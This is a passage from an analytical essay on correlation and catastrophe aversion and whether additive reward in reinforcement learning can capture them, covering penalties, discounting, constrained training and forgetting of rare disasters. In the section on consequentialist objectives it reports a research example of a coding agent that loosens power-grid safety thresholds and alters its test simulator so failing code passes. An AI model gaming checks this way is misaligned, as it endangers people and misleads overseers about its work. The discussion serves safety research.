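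The average results of all three experiments are evidence against indifference, but they suggest different things about how common correlation aversion is. According to Andersen and colleagues, only about 5% of their sample were neutral or liked correlation. In the Rotterdam experiment, only a minority were clearly averse to it. Some of this gap comes from the methods. Andersen and colleagues plotted predicted values from a model fitted to the whole sample, which may hide differences between individuals, whereas Rohde and Yu classified each student by a few noisy valuations. Direct comparisons may also make correlation more noticeable. Rohde and Yu mention an experiment by Ebert and van de Kuilen in which people choosing between opposite and matching payments picked the opposite ones in 1.92 of three choices on average, compared with the 1.5 expected from guessing.

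The experiments don't establish where the aversion comes from. People may add up utilities over time but give probabilities more or less weight than their stated values. If someone treats a 50% chance of the better outcome as 40%, the all-or-nothing coin, which gives a discounted total of 19 or 0, is worth 0.4 × 19 = 7.6 to her. The offsetting coin gives 10 or 9 and is worth 9.4. She is averse to correlation even though she values every sure sequence by its discounted sum. Andersen and his colleagues allowed for such weighting and still found aversion, with η rising to 0.47.

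The source of the aversion matters to a designer who wants an agent to act on a person's behalf. A sum of rewards can express aversion that comes from η, provided the state records the running total, but it can't express aversion that comes from the weighting of probabilities, because that weighting violates the independence axiom.

Saving is a more basic difficulty, as it was in the wage surveys. Opposite payments give a student a sure €15 in total, while matching payments give her €10 or €20. If she dislikes risk to her total wealth, she will prefer the opposite payments even if her utility from consumption is additive over time. Rohde and Yu found similar results when the second payment came 23 weeks after the first, which they take as a sign that saving was not a problem. But people can still treat two payments 23 weeks apart as one sum of money. These experiments are therefore fairly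 clear evidence of how people want an agent to handle their income, but weaker evidence of how they want it to handle good and bad years of life.

### From dates to people

Rheinberger and Treich (2016), in *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe*, define catastrophe aversion in a way that closely parallels correlation aversion. They compare risks with the same expected number of deaths and call a risk more catastrophic if the possible death tolls are more spread out. Suppose 100 people each have a 1% chance of dying. If their risks are independent, probably no more than two people will die. If the only risk is a single accident that would kill them all, there is a 99% chance of no deaths and a 1% chance of 100. A catastrophe-averse person prefers the independent risks, while someone who considers only expected deaths is indifferent, because the expected number is one in both cases.

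Avoiding shared risks seems right in some cases, and preferring them seems right in others. The US President and Vice President do not fly together, because losing both would be much more than twice as bad as losing one. In 1968, Thomas Schelling imagined a family of four who must fly and can choose among four planes, one of which is defective. Each member has a 25% chance of dying however they split up. If they take separate planes, one of them will certainly die and the others will grieve. If they fly together, there is a 75% chance that nobody dies and almost no chance that anybody is bereaved, so Schelling thought society should encourage them to fly together.

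In both cases, the concern depends on how the people are connected. A country needs somebody to take over, and a family does not want to lose only some of its members. A designer could include either concern as a separate consequence, such as an interruption of government or the grief of survivors, without adopting a general rule about deaths that happen together.

### What people want of safety policy

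Slovic, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff asked in 1984 how much weight a single accident that kills N people should have compared with N accidents that each kill one. Rheinberger and Treich report that the three researchers had several hundred students choose between reducing the frequency of accidents that kill one person and that of accidents that kill 300. More than 70% chose to reduce the small accidents, even though reducing the large ones would have cut expected deaths by 10%.

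Most later surveys had similar results. Rheinberger and Treich list 19 results from studies published between 1981 and 2012. Thirteen indicate a preference for the more catastrophic risk, three indicate catastrophe aversion and three are mixed. Of 222 people Jones-Lee and Loomes surveyed about the London Underground, 67% thought 25–30 deaths in separate accidents were worse than the same number in one accident, and 20% thought the single accident was worse. In Sweden, members of the public preferred preventing frequent road accidents with one death each to preventing rare large ones, while public administrators were evenly divided.

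The death toll is the same in both cases of the Underground question, so the question is not really about risk. Someone who cared only about the number of deaths would be indifferent between the cases, whether or not she was averse to gambling with lives. The people who thought separate accidents were worse may have been thinking of the number of frightening events, or of what repeated accidents reveal about how a railway is run. In a study by Rheinberger, respondents said that the authorities should be accountable for many small accidents but tended to excuse a rare large one as bad luck. Those are reasons to fix a badly managed system, but they don't show that 100 deaths matter less when they happen together.

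The wording of the question also strongly affects people's answers. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease expected to kill 600. Under one, 400 people would certainly die. The other had a one-third chance of no deaths and a two-thirds chance of 600. When the description mentioned only deaths, 22% chose the certain result. When it mentioned only lives saved, 72% did. Druckman later described both the deaths and the lives saved, and 43% chose the certain result. A designer who wanted to copy the public's attitude to catastrophe would first have to choose which description to use.

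The exceptions mostly involve unusual respondents or unusually frightening risks. Twenty-two senior French officials were strongly catastrophe-averse, but they were responsible for local safety and may have had other constraints in mind. Itaoka and colleagues found aversion to nuclear accidents, but their respondents focused on the number of deaths and paid little attention to the probability. In a study by Hammerton and colleagues, 100 of 118 people would rather sacrifice one person for certain than let each of 100 people face an independent 1% risk of death. When Keller and Sarin repeated the question, 42 of 53 people preferred the shared risk.

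These answers are to hypothetical questions about decisions few people have had to make, and most of the questions involve fewer than 1,000 deaths. Cass Sunstein compares three problems that each cause 200 expected deaths: a certain loss of 200 people, an even chance of losing 400, and a one-in-a-million chance of losing 200 million. He would give the third priority because he thinks losing about two-thirds of the US population would be far more than a million times as bad as losing 200 people. Such a loss would destroy institutions as well as lives. People's preferences about road accidents give little reason to disagree with him.

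### Large accidents in an additive objective

Rheinberger fitted a simple formula to choices about road safety, in which the harm of an accident with d deaths is d^γ. If γ is 1, only the expected number of deaths matters. If γ is above 1, large accidents count more than in proportion to their death toll, and if it is below 1, they count less. He estimated γ at 0.84, which makes one accident that kills 100 people about as bad as 48 accidents that kill one person each. A γ of 1.2 would make it about as bad as 251 such accidents.

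An agent with an additive reward can use any of these values. If each accident happens within one period, the designer can set the reward for that period to −d^γ and add up the rewards over time. The reward is then additive over periods but not over people, so the agent treats one accident that kills 100 people differently from 100 separate accidents that kill one person each. A designer who is averse to large accidents therefore doesn't need to abandon an additive objective. As with the farmer's harvests, she would need a record of the past only if accidents in different periods made each other worse.

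### Equal risks and joint deaths

In 1980 Ralph Keeney identified a conflict between avoiding catastrophes and sharing risk fairly. Suppose two people face independent risks of death that add up to 20%, and a planner can divide the risk between them.

| Risks of the two people | No deaths | One death | Two deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% and 10% | 81% | 18% | 1% |
| 5% and 15% | 80.75% | 18.5% | 0.75% |
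| 0% and 20% | 80% | 20% | 0% |

The expected number of deaths is 0.2 in every row. But as the risks become more equal, the chance that both people die rises, and so does the chance that neither does. If fairness matters to the planner, she will prefer the first row, which is the most catastrophic. If she wants above all to avoid two deaths, she has to put the whole risk on one person.

A little algebra shows that the conflict does not depend on these numbers. Call the two risks q₁ and q₂, and let h(1) and h(2) be the harm of one death and of two, with no harm if nobody dies. The expected harm is

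(q₁ + q₂)h(1) + q₁q₂[h(2) − 2h(1)].

Dividing the risk differently changes only the product q₁q₂, which is largest when the risks are equal. If two deaths are more than twice as bad as one, the planner should make the risks as unequal as possible. If she prefers equal risks, she must think that two deaths are less than twice as bad as one. If two deaths are exactly twice as bad as one, she doesn't care how the risk is divided.

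Keller and Sarin gave people a larger version of this choice. A health officer has a limited supply of serum for 100 islanders. She can give everybody the same dose, which leaves each with a 10% risk of dying, or give all of it to the 50 northerners, which leaves them with a 5% risk and the 50 southerners with 15%. All but one of 53 people chose the equal doses. Rheinberger and Treich count this as evidence for accepting catastrophes, since the number of deaths varies more with equal doses. But the difference is tiny, with a standard deviation of 3.00 deaths for equal doses and 2.96 for unequal ones. When Keller and Sarin also asked which option was fairer, the answers matched people's choices almost perfectly. The experiment therefore shows that people care about fairness, but it shows very little about how they feel about catastrophes.

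The conflict depends on the assumption that the planner values only the number of deaths. Suppose she tosses a coin to decide which of two people gets all the serum. Before the toss, each has a 10% risk of dying, but the probability that both die is 0.75%, the same as if she had picked one of them herself. Tossing the coin is fair and avoids the extra risk of two deaths. However, if she values only the number of deaths, she has no reason to toss it, because the death toll has the same distribution either way. To prefer the coin, she has to value each person's chances as well as the outcome. That preference violates the independence axiom, because it ranks a mixture of two options above both of them.

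### A collapse that lasts

Climate change could bring both kinds of correlation at once, since a collapse would harm many people and continue for many years. Rheinberger and Treich say economists usually model this risk with one representative person who maximises expected utility over uncertain consumption. If that person's utility is additive over time, she may be very averse to a bad year but has no further aversion to a long run of them. According to *Recursive Preferences, Correlation Aversion, and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty*, aversion to persistent risks is the main driver of the results in many economic models that instead use recursive utility, including models of climate policy.

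A simplified calculation shows how much the choice of objective can matter. Suppose there is a 1% chance of an immediate collapse, and each of the next 100 years has a utility of 0 if it happens and 1 if it doesn't. A policy removes the risk but lowers utility by the same share every year. The table gives the largest share worth accepting, without discounting, for an additive objective, for the power formula with the Danish estimate of η, and for exponential utility of the total, which is a multiplicative form. The middle column shows how cautious each objective is by giving the number of certain good years that is as good as an even chance of 100 good years or none.

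| Objective | Sure years equal to an even chance of 100 or none | Largest share worth paying |
|---|---|---|
| Additive | 50 | 1% |
| Power formula, η = 0.32 | 36 | 1.5% |
| Exponential, α = 0.01 | 38 | 1.7% |
| Exponential, α = 0.02 | 28 | 3.1% |
| Exponential, α = 0.05 | 14 | 18% |

When there is no risk, all five objectives rank futures by total utility, so we can't tell the objectives apart by observing how people save in that case. But the most cautious objective justifies a sacrifice 18 times as large as the additive one does.

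The Danish estimate makes only a modest difference here, but it comes from gambles over a few thousand kroner, so it is weak evidence about how people would gamble with decades of their own lives, let alone how they would want a government to treat the end of civilisation. The public safety surveys are no better, because respondents mostly considered accidents that society would survive.

A designer also has to decide what the curve applies to. She could apply it to each person's lifetime total and then add up the results across people. The objective would then be averse to long runs of bad years within a life, but its expected value wouldn't change if people's misfortunes coincided, because it would depend only on each person's own prospects. If she applied the curve to the combined total for everybody, the objective would be averse to coinciding misfortunes too. The experiments with money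 somewhat support caution about each person's own prospects, but the surveys give little support for extending that caution across people. To justify extending it, she would need a reason like Sunstein's, that some losses destroy what the survivors would need to recover.

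## Whether a large penalty amounts to aversion to catastrophe

Defenders of additive discounted reward say that a designer worried about catastrophe should give it a very low reward. How well this works depends partly on arithmetic and partly on the kind of aversion she has.

### How large the penalty has to be

Suppose an agent can follow a safe policy that earns 1 per step, or a risky policy that earns 1.1 per step and has a one-in-a-million chance of disaster at each step. The risky policy gains an extra 0.1 per step but loses a millionth of the penalty on average, so the agent prefers the safe policy only if the penalty exceeds 0.1 × 1,000,000 = 100,000. This assumes that the agent receives the full penalty immediately and continues afterwards.

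With a penalty of 90,000, the agent takes the risk at every step, and over a million steps it has a 63% chance of at least one disaster. It is still doing what the designer asked, because, ignoring discounting, it gains 100,000 in extra reward over those steps and loses 90,000 in penalties on average. If the designer finds that trade-off appalling, she set the penalty too low.

The designer might set no penalty and instead let the disaster end the episode, so that the agent loses all later reward. With a discount factor of 0.99, however, all future reward is worth only about 100. The safe policy is worth 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100 and the risky one about 109.99, so the agent takes the risk. It would still narrowly favor the risky policy if the chance of disaster were one in a thousand per step.

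*Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* (2019) explains that a discount factor can also be read as a hazard rate. An agent with a discount factor of 0.99 then behaves as if everything had a 1% chance of ending at each step, so an additional one-in-a-million risk hardly matters by comparison.

In some standard simulated walking tasks, a fall ends the episode, and the agent receives a constant "alive bonus" for every step before that. Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022) remove this bonus in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* because it builds the safety objective into the ordinary reward. In the example above, a bonus would have to be about 1,000 per step to make the agent choose the safe policy, a thousand times the reward it gets for its work.

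If each step has a negative reward, ending the episode early can increase the agent's total reward. *ROSARL* (Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which an unsafe state is one step from the start and the goal is two steps away. Every step has a reward of −1, and the agent heads for the unsafe state unless the penalty there is more than 2.

### Harm that arrives late

The agent discounts a penalty t steps away by γᵗ, so the designer has to multiply the penalty by 1/γᵗ to deter the agent as strongly as an immediate penalty would.

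| Discount factor | Multiplier if harm comes 100 steps later | Multiplier if harm comes 1,000 steps later |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 38,000 | 6 × 10⁴⁵ |
| 0.99 | 2.7 | 23,000 |
| 0.999 | 1.1 | 2.7 |

If the disaster in the first example comes 1,000 steps after the risky action, the penalty has to exceed 2.3 billion instead of 100,000.

Thomas and colleagues derive a formula for penalties of this kind when every action has a certain effect. They are concerned with states that are not yet disasters but make one inevitable, such as a car going too fast to stop before it reaches a pedestrian. If the disaster always follows within H steps, and the agent pays C at every step from then on, it avoids such states as long as

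C > (r_max − r_min)/γᴴ − r_max,

where r_max and r_min are the highest and lowest ordinary rewards per step. The formula comes from comparing the best that an unsafe action could bring, H steps at r_max followed by −C for ever, with the worst that a safe one could bring, r_min for ever. With rewards between 0 and 1 and a discount factor of 0.99, C has to exceed only 0.11 if H is 10, but it has to exceed 23,000 if H is 1,000.

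Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021) prove a similar result in *Safe Value Functions*. If the effects of actions are certain and the time to failure has an upper limit, some finite penalty makes the agent avoid failure whenever it can, and any larger penalty leaves the best behaviour unchanged. They warn that the penalty may have to be extremely large if the agent is short-sighted relative to the time failure takes. In both results, an action either leads to disaster or does not, so the penalty never has to make up for a tiny probability of disaster as well as the delay before it.

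She could avoid the huge multipliers by raising the discount factor, but that changes how the agent values everything else. She could discount disasters separately, but then the state has to include the time, as Pitis showed. Or she could apply the penalty when the harm becomes inevitable, if she can recognise that moment.

### Harm within a step and harm across steps

A penalty fully expresses the first of the four senses of catastrophe aversion, giving one outcome a very low value. As the road accident formula showed, it can also express the view that harm grows faster than the number of people hurt, provided they are all hurt in the same step.

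A penalty works less well for harm that builds up over several steps. Suppose a farmer plants for two years. A safe crop brings 4 a year. A risky crop brings 10 a year, but it fails one year in five and then brings nothing. If it fails both years, she loses a further 100.

| What she plants | Average value |
|---|---|
| Safe crop in both years | 8 |
| Risky crop in both years | 12 |
| One of each, in a fixed order | 12 |
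| Risky crop, then safe if the first failed and risky if not | 15.2 |

If an agent farms on her behalf and receives a penalty of x for every failed harvest, the risky crop is worth 8 − 0.2x to it each year. The agent plants the risky crop in both years if x is below 20, and the safe crop in both years if x is above 20. No value of x makes it switch to the safe crop only after a failure. If the state records the last harvest, a penalty of 100 for a second failure in a row is enough to produce the best plan.

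### A limit on the probability of disaster

Suppose a designer wants as much reward as possible with at most a 1% chance of disaster. A careful policy earns 5 with no risk, a moderate policy earns 8 with a 1% risk, and a bold policy earns 10 with a 2% risk, so she prefers the moderate policy. If disaster carries a penalty of D, the three policies are worth 5, 8 − 0.01D and 10 − 0.02D, and any penalty between 200 and 300 ranks the moderate policy highest.

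If the moderate policy earns only 7, no penalty makes the agent choose it, just as no fixed weights made the can-collecting robot choose its balanced policy. The designer can do better than the moderate policy by tossing a fair coin between the careful and bold policies, which earns 7.5 on average with a 1% risk. This mixture is optimal only when the penalty is exactly 250, and always choosing the bold policy is then optimal too, as in Szepesvári's test case. Massiani and colleagues find the same kind of tie in their own example and conclude that penalties alone are ill-suited to tasks that allow some risk.

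These ties also occur in ordinary tasks. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) describes an agent that must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions and as much of the rest as possible at a point between them. Suppose a step at the midpoint earns 1 and a step in either region earns w. If w is below 1, the agent never stays in a region for two steps in a row, so it spends half its time at the midpoint and has too little left for the regions. If w is above 1, it stays in one region permanently. If w is exactly 1, all its options are equally good.

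Calvo-Fullana and colleagues point out that the right weights generally depend on how the environment responds to actions, which the designer may not know. They propose making the weights part of the state and adjusting them while the agent operates, much as Szepesvári's algorithm adjusts λ. The agent never settles on one policy, but in the long run it meets its requirements and earns close to the best possible reward. This method is much better suited to a patrol than to preventing a disaster, because the weight on safety would fall during any long spell without an accident and rise only after one had happened.

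### Absolute priority and continuity

With any finite penalty D, the agent accepts a small enough chance of disaster in exchange for any gain. For a gain of 1, it accepts any chance below 1/D. The continuity axiom requires some such threshold to exist.

*Beyond Scalar Rewards* replaces continuity with an axiom called "Safety First", under which a lottery with any chance of disaster is worse than every safe lottery. Suppose an agent can choose between a sure 6 and a gamble that pays 10 unless disaster strikes. If its utility for disaster is finite, the gamble's value approaches 10 as the chance of disaster shrinks, so the agent prefers the gamble once that chance is small enough. A larger finite penalty lowers this threshold but keeps it above zero. Under Safety First, the agent prefers the sure 6 unless the chance of disaster is exactly zero. The paper represents these preferences with a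 lexicographic objective that ranks lotteries first by their probability of disaster and then by their ordinary utility.

If the agent has finitely many policies, a large enough penalty still produces the same choice as an absolute priority on avoiding disaster. Nangue Tasse and colleagues calculate a sufficient penalty for tasks without discounting. An unsafe policy can gain at most the range of ordinary rewards per step times the longest expected length of an episode, and it raises the chance of disaster by at least some minimum amount. The penalty is the maximum gain divided by that minimum increase. With a reward range of 1, episodes of up to 100 steps and a minimum increase of one in a million, the penalty is 100 million. The paper also claims that no smaller penalty works, but that cannot be true in general, because the agent may need no penalty if the safe goal is closer than the unsafe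 state.

If the agent can choose from a continuous range of risks, even an enormous penalty may not make it avoid risk entirely. Suppose a vehicle receives a reward of 100√p for driving at a speed that carries a probability p of a fatal crash. If a crash carries a penalty of D, the vehicle's best choice of p is (50/D)². A penalty of 5,000 reduces the risk to one in 10,000 and a penalty of 50,000 reduces it to one in a million, but no finite penalty reduces it to zero. This result depends on how steeply the reward rises near p = 0. If the reward were proportional to p, a large enough finite penalty would make the vehicle stop.

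A designer who wants to rank several kinds of disaster has to make each penalty large enough to dominate the one below it. *Safety-Aware Task Composition for Discrete and Continuous Reinforcement Learning* (2023) uses such a hierarchy. When actions have deterministic effects, its penalty multiplier is the maximum number of extra steps the agent will take to avoid an undesirable region, whereas an absolute priority would make the agent accept a detour of any length.

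This difference may seldom matter in practice. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* acknowledges that objectives that allow no trade-offs may be uncommon, and that a single reward may be enough for a specific task in a known, fixed environment. An absolute priority has an advantage over a large penalty when the designer must write the objective before she knows where the agent will operate, because she cannot yet work out how large the penalty needs to be.

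### Penalties that stop all useful work

If ordinary work carries some risk, too large a penalty can make the agent stop working. Suppose any work has a one-in-100-million chance of immediate disaster, and the agent from the earlier example can earn 1 per step, or 1.1 with an additional one-in-a-million risk. It can also stand still, which earns nothing and is safe. The penalty has to exceed 100,000 to rule out the risky policy, but above 100 million the agent prefers to stand still.

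That leaves a wide margin for error, but the margin disappears if the additional harm from the risky policy comes 1,000 steps later and the discount factor is 0.99. The penalty then has to exceed 2.3 billion to rule out the risky policy, and at that level the agent won't work at all. So no single penalty for the disaster gives the designer what she wants, even though it is sensible to prefer careful work to both recklessness and idleness.

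Oversized penalties also make training harder. Massiani and colleagues mention poor exploration and numerical problems, and they expect the smallest sufficient penalty to work best in practice. Nangue Tasse and colleagues find that larger penalties make agents learn more slowly.

The agent's decision depends on the penalty multiplied by the probability of disaster, so an agent that underestimates the probability by a factor of ten behaves as if the penalty were a tenth as large. Experience corrects such a mistake slowly when disasters are rare. Someone who wants to be 95% confident that the chance of disaster is below one in a million per step needs about three million independent steps without an accident.

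### Disasters that nobody listed

These calculations all assume that someone has specified which outcomes are disasters. In Thomas and colleagues' method, for example, an engineer specifies the unsafe states. If she leaves one out, the agent receives no penalty for reaching it, however large the other penalties are. Suppose one disastrous plan among a million has no penalty and scores slightly higher than every safe plan. An agent that picks plans at random will choose it once in a million tries on average, but an agent that can find the highest-scoring plan will choose it every time.

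*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) develops this worry into a theorem. In its model, a designer has a true reward for every outcome, where an outcome can be an entire course of events. Her preferences are too complex to write down, so she gives the agent a fixed substitute, the proxy reward. The agent learns how its environment works and then chooses the policy with the highest expected proxy reward. The paper calls such objectives consequentialist because they score outcomes, not the actions that led to them.

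They define catastrophe using two benchmarks. The first is the best average true reward a policy can achieve when it reflects no information about the environment or the designer's preferences. A humanoid robot with an untrained network, for instance, will probably fall over and lie there, which is useless but harmless. The second is the average true reward when a very capable agent maximises the best proxy that contains no information about the designer's preferences. They expect this to be far worse, because the agent would rearrange the world to suit an essentially arbitrary goal. An agent's performance is catastrophic if its average true reward falls below a chosen threshold between the two benchmarks.

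Marklund and his co-authors give the example of a coding agent that maintains the software for an energy grid. Its reward depends on the number of outages and on whether the code passes simulated tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them, and it modifies the simulator so that the code still passes. This puts the grid at risk of a catastrophic blackout. The designer could penalise this trick once she had thought of it, but they argue that there are too many possible tricks to list in advance.

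The theorem gives a lower bound on how much the proxy has to contain. Let v be the threshold, and let q be the second benchmark plus half the standard deviation of the reward it describes. For each outcome, take the probability that a capable agent could bring it about if it tried, averaged over the possible environments, and let a be the highest of these probabilities. To keep the agent's average true reward at v or above, the proxy must contain at least

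(1/a) × [v log₂(v/q) + (1 − v) log₂((1 − v)/(1 − q))]

bits of information about the true reward. The expression in square brackets grows with the information needed to identify one acceptable outcome. The factor 1/a is there because the designer writes the proxy without knowing which outcomes the agent will be able to reach. If each outcome is within reach in only one environment in a million, she needs something like a million acceptable outcomes to be reasonably sure that the agent can reach one of them.

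With v = 0.5, q = 0.001 and a = 10⁻⁹, the expression in brackets is about 4, so the bound is about 4 billion bits, or half a gigabyte. That is too much to write by hand, but it is possible to learn that much from data. Marklund and colleagues expect the real figure to be far higher. They suggest that describing a single outcome for the coding agent might take terabytes, and that the designer might need millions or billions of outcomes. The practical conclusion depends on these estimates, which the theorem does not establish.

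The theorem also assumes that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent, so an agent that learns one blackout is bad learns nothing about a nearly identical blackout. Marklund and his co-authors recognise this limitation and prove a second version, in which outcomes fall into known groups and every outcome in a group has the same reward. The bound then depends on how easily the agent can reach a group. They argue that this hardly helps, but they assume that the agent can reach either all the outcomes in a group or none of them. If the agent could reach some broad group in half of the possible environments, 1/a would be at most 2, and with the same v and q the bound would be no more than about 8 bits. The theorem would then no longer show that a safe proxy is hard to write, although it might still be.

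The theorem also assumes that the designer's preferences are independent of what the agent can achieve. That is doubtful for people, who formed their preferences in the world where the agent will act and already find many achievable outcomes tolerable. Even if all the conditions hold, the theorem covers only a proxy that the designer fixes in advance. An agent that asks questions and accepts corrections as it acts might need much less information at the start, but Marklund et al. leave open when this would avert catastrophe.

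The theorem applies even if the proxy is not a sum. The proxy scores whole outcomes, so it can depend on the entire history and include any degree of correlation aversion. A probability limit or an absolute priority also needs a definition of disaster, so it misses an unforeseen disaster as easily as a penalty does. Unlisted disasters are therefore a reason to distrust fixed objectives in general, but little reason to prefer one of these alternatives to a sum.

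Marklund and colleagues also show that a less capable agent can be more useful. They limit how far the agent's policy may depart from the uninformed policies behind the first benchmark, and they vary that limit. If some of those policies can turn out better than others, then for any positive amount of information, some combination of proxy and limit lets the agent beat the first benchmark on average. Developers already do something similar when they keep a model close to its state before reinforcement learning or stop its training early. The theorem shows that a suitable limit exists, but it does not give the designer a way to find it.

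## Whether trained agents avoid rare catastrophes

Even if a designer writes down a suitable objective, the trained agent may not pursue it, because it learns only from the situations it meets in training. Disasters seldom happen when training goes well, so the agent has few examples to learn from and may later forget them.

### Disasters missing from the sample

Suppose an agent can earn 1 per step safely, or 1.1 per step with a one-in-a-million chance of disaster each time. If a disaster carries a penalty of 200,000, the risky policy is worth only 0.9 per step on average, so the agent should choose the safe one. But if it learns by trying the risky policy for 100,000 steps, it has a 90% chance of never encountering a disaster. Its average reward is then 1.1, and it wrongly concludes that the risky policy is better. If one disaster happens, the average falls to −0.9 and the risk looks ten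 times as high as it is.

A larger penalty doesn't make the risk any easier to estimate, because doubling the penalty doubles both the risky policy's true expected penalty and the error in the agent's estimate of it. To get within about 10% of the true value, the agent needs to experience roughly 100 disasters, which would take 100 million steps at a rate of one disaster per million steps. A designer who has a simulator and knows where the disaster is can instead start many episodes close to it.

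Objectives that concentrate on the worst cases need even more data, because they use only a small part of the agent's experience. With 1,000 episodes, an agent's estimate of the average of its worst 0.1% of outcomes, called the conditional value at risk (CVaR), relies on a single episode. In *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization*, Tangri and Calliess (2026) develop a way to limit the probability that costs exceed a threshold, and find that estimates of CVaR become unstable when the allowed probability is small.

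*Deep catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning* (2026) tries to overcome the shortage of examples with extreme value theory, a way of estimating the chances of events more extreme than any on record. The method measures how quickly losses above a threshold become rarer as they get larger, then extrapolates. If one episode in 100 loses more than 10, and every further 10 makes a loss ten times rarer, then about one episode in a million loses more than 50. This is reasonable if the worst losses are larger versions of the moderate ones. It would not work for a robot whose everyday scrapes against the wall have nothing to do with its chance of falling down the stairs.

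### Agents that forget

An agent that has learned to avoid a disaster may still go back to it. Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2016), in *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear*, traced this to how deep Q-networks learn. A deep Q-network is a neural network that estimates the return from each available action, typically trained on a store of recent experiences. Once the agent avoids a disaster, uneventful steps gradually replace the examples of it in the store. Later updates can then shift the network's estimates for the dangerous states, because the data no longer contains examples that would correct them. Even an enormous penalty stops affecting these updates once the experiences that included it have left the store.

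Lipton and his co-authors built a simple game to show the problem. A player stands on a hill at a position between 0 and 1, and each turn she moves 0.01 to the left or right, plus some random noise. Her reward is her position, so she earns more the higher she climbs to the right, but she falls off if she passes either end. Her best strategy is to climb to a certain point and then turn back. A network trained on the game quickly learned to do this, but with more training it drifted into always moving right, and it kept falling off occasionally.

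Their remedy is a second network, the fear model, which estimates the probability that a state will lead to catastrophe within a few steps. It has its own stores of dangerous and safe states, and it draws half of its training examples from each, so it does not forget the dangerous ones. The agent then learns from

reward + best estimated value of the next state − λ × fear of the next state,

where λ sets the strength of the fear. This is still a sum of rewards, with a learned penalty for being near danger. With rewards between 0 and 1, if the best policy enters the danger zone with a probability of at most ε, the penalty reduces the agent's average reward by at most λε.

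On the hill, every agent with a fear model stopped falling off within 14 runs. Replaying catastrophes more often did not help an ordinary network. In a task of balancing a pole on a moving cart, the fear model had to detect danger earlier. On the bad runs it did so only five steps before the pole fell, too late to recover, so the researchers extended the danger zone to 20 steps.

They also tested the method on three Atari games, counting every lost life as a catastrophe. Agents trained with it scored higher than ordinary agents in all three games, but in *Seaquest* they lost lives about as often. Losing a life in these games is common and does little harm, so the experiments are good evidence that the method remedies forgetting, but little evidence of how it handles disasters that an agent has met once or never.

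*Trial without Error* (2017) found similar forgetting in the game *Pong*. A human overseer first blocked every catastrophic action. Afterwards, the agent could take such actions but was penalized for them, and its catastrophe rate settled at a low level above zero. The rate fell further only when the experimenters switched off learning, and even then an agent that still chose its actions partly at random attempted about three catastrophes per 1,000 episodes. Switching off learning keeps an agent from forgetting known dangers, but also prevents it from learning about new ones.

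### Penalties, limits and worst-case training

Alex Ray, Joshua Achiam and Dario Amodei introduced Safety Gym, a common test for agents with limits on harm, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019). *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* (2024) describes it as the first standard set of environments for safe reinforcement learning. Simulated robots carry out tasks among hazards, and a cost signal, separate from the reward, records unsafe behaviour.

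A constrained agent often adjusts the weight on this cost as it trains, much as Szepesvári's algorithm adjusts λ. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) notes that this weight can be hard to tune, and quotes Ray and his co-authors' conclusion that success in Safety Gym would need stronger or better-tuned algorithms.

Nangue Tasse and colleagues later compared constrained agents with an agent trained using only a penalty. In one of the original Safety Gym tasks, the penalty agent was safer than the constrained agents but struggled to reach its goals. The comparison was uneven because the constrained agents were trained only to keep their costs within a limit of 25, the limit Ray and his co-authors had used, and not to reduce them to zero. Such a limit also allows frequent minor accidents, so it is a poor model of a rare catastrophe.

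*SB-TRPO* (2025) sets the limit to zero for ten established constrained methods and compares them with a new one. It uses Safety Gymnasium, an extended version of Safety Gym, where robots have to avoid hazards or control their speed. It selects the best results only from methods that earn a positive reward and have a safety probability of at least 50%, which is a low threshold when the concern is one-in-a-million events.

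A test can distinguish between objectives only if they lead to different actions. *Beyond Expected Values* (2026) therefore uses five environments in which the action with the best average differs from the one with the best CVaR. In one, a gambler who bets aggressively maximises her expected growth but risks bankruptcy. In another, a short route through a maze carries a high risk of a severe penalty from a guard, while a longer route is safe. A high risk is easy to discover, though, so the maze tests whether an agent avoids a known danger, not whether it can learn about a rare one.

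*Safety-Contract Graph Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Network Security Response* (2026) compares all three kinds of training on agents defending a simulated computer network against attack. An episode counts as catastrophic if it crosses an alert threshold. The agents used different types of neural network to process information about the computer network.

| Training | Catastrophic episodes |
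|---|---|
| Expected return, simple network | 1.5% |
| Expected return, graph network | 1.0% |
| Expected return, graph network with attention | 3.5% |
| CVaR | 9.0% |
| Constrained, graph network with attention | 0% |
| Constraints, CVaR and a safety shield together | 0.3% |

Training on CVaR produced the most catastrophes. One likely reason is that CVaR measures the worst returns, and a bad return doesn't always mean that the agent crossed the alert threshold. Among the agents trained on expected return, the one with attention had the best average return in its worst 10% of episodes (−5,864) but also the most catastrophes. Adding a constraint to that agent eliminated the catastrophes but lowered that average to −9,694. An agent is therefore likely to avoid a catastrophe only if the catastrophe affects the quantity it is trained on.

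These rates are based on few episodes. The first row reflects three catastrophes in 200 episodes, and the second reflects one in 100. Even if the constrained agent had had no catastrophes in 200 episodes, its true rate could plausibly be as high as 1.5%. The gap between 9% and 1.5% is harder to attribute to chance, but it comes from a single simulated task.

### One score for a whole response

Additivity restricts the training of a language model less than the training of a robot. The model writes its response one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the state at each step is the prompt plus everything written so far. As in Skalse and Abate's tree-shaped environments, the state therefore contains the history that a Markov reward would otherwise miss. Developers commonly give the finished response a single score, which can be any function of the text. If a developer thinks two false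 medical claims in one answer are ten times as bad as one, she can score answers that way.

Additivity also limits which preferences a developer can train into a model when she averages scores over many responses. Suppose 1,000 copies of a model each review a different program, and each copy has a 0.1% chance of missing a serious flaw. The expected average score is the same whether the copies make mistakes independently or all fail together because of a shared blind spot. A developer who scores each review separately therefore cannot make the model averse to shared blind spots. She would have to score a batch of reviews together. Likewise, additivity restricts her over a long task if she scores each turn and adds up the scores, but not if she scores the whole task once at the end.

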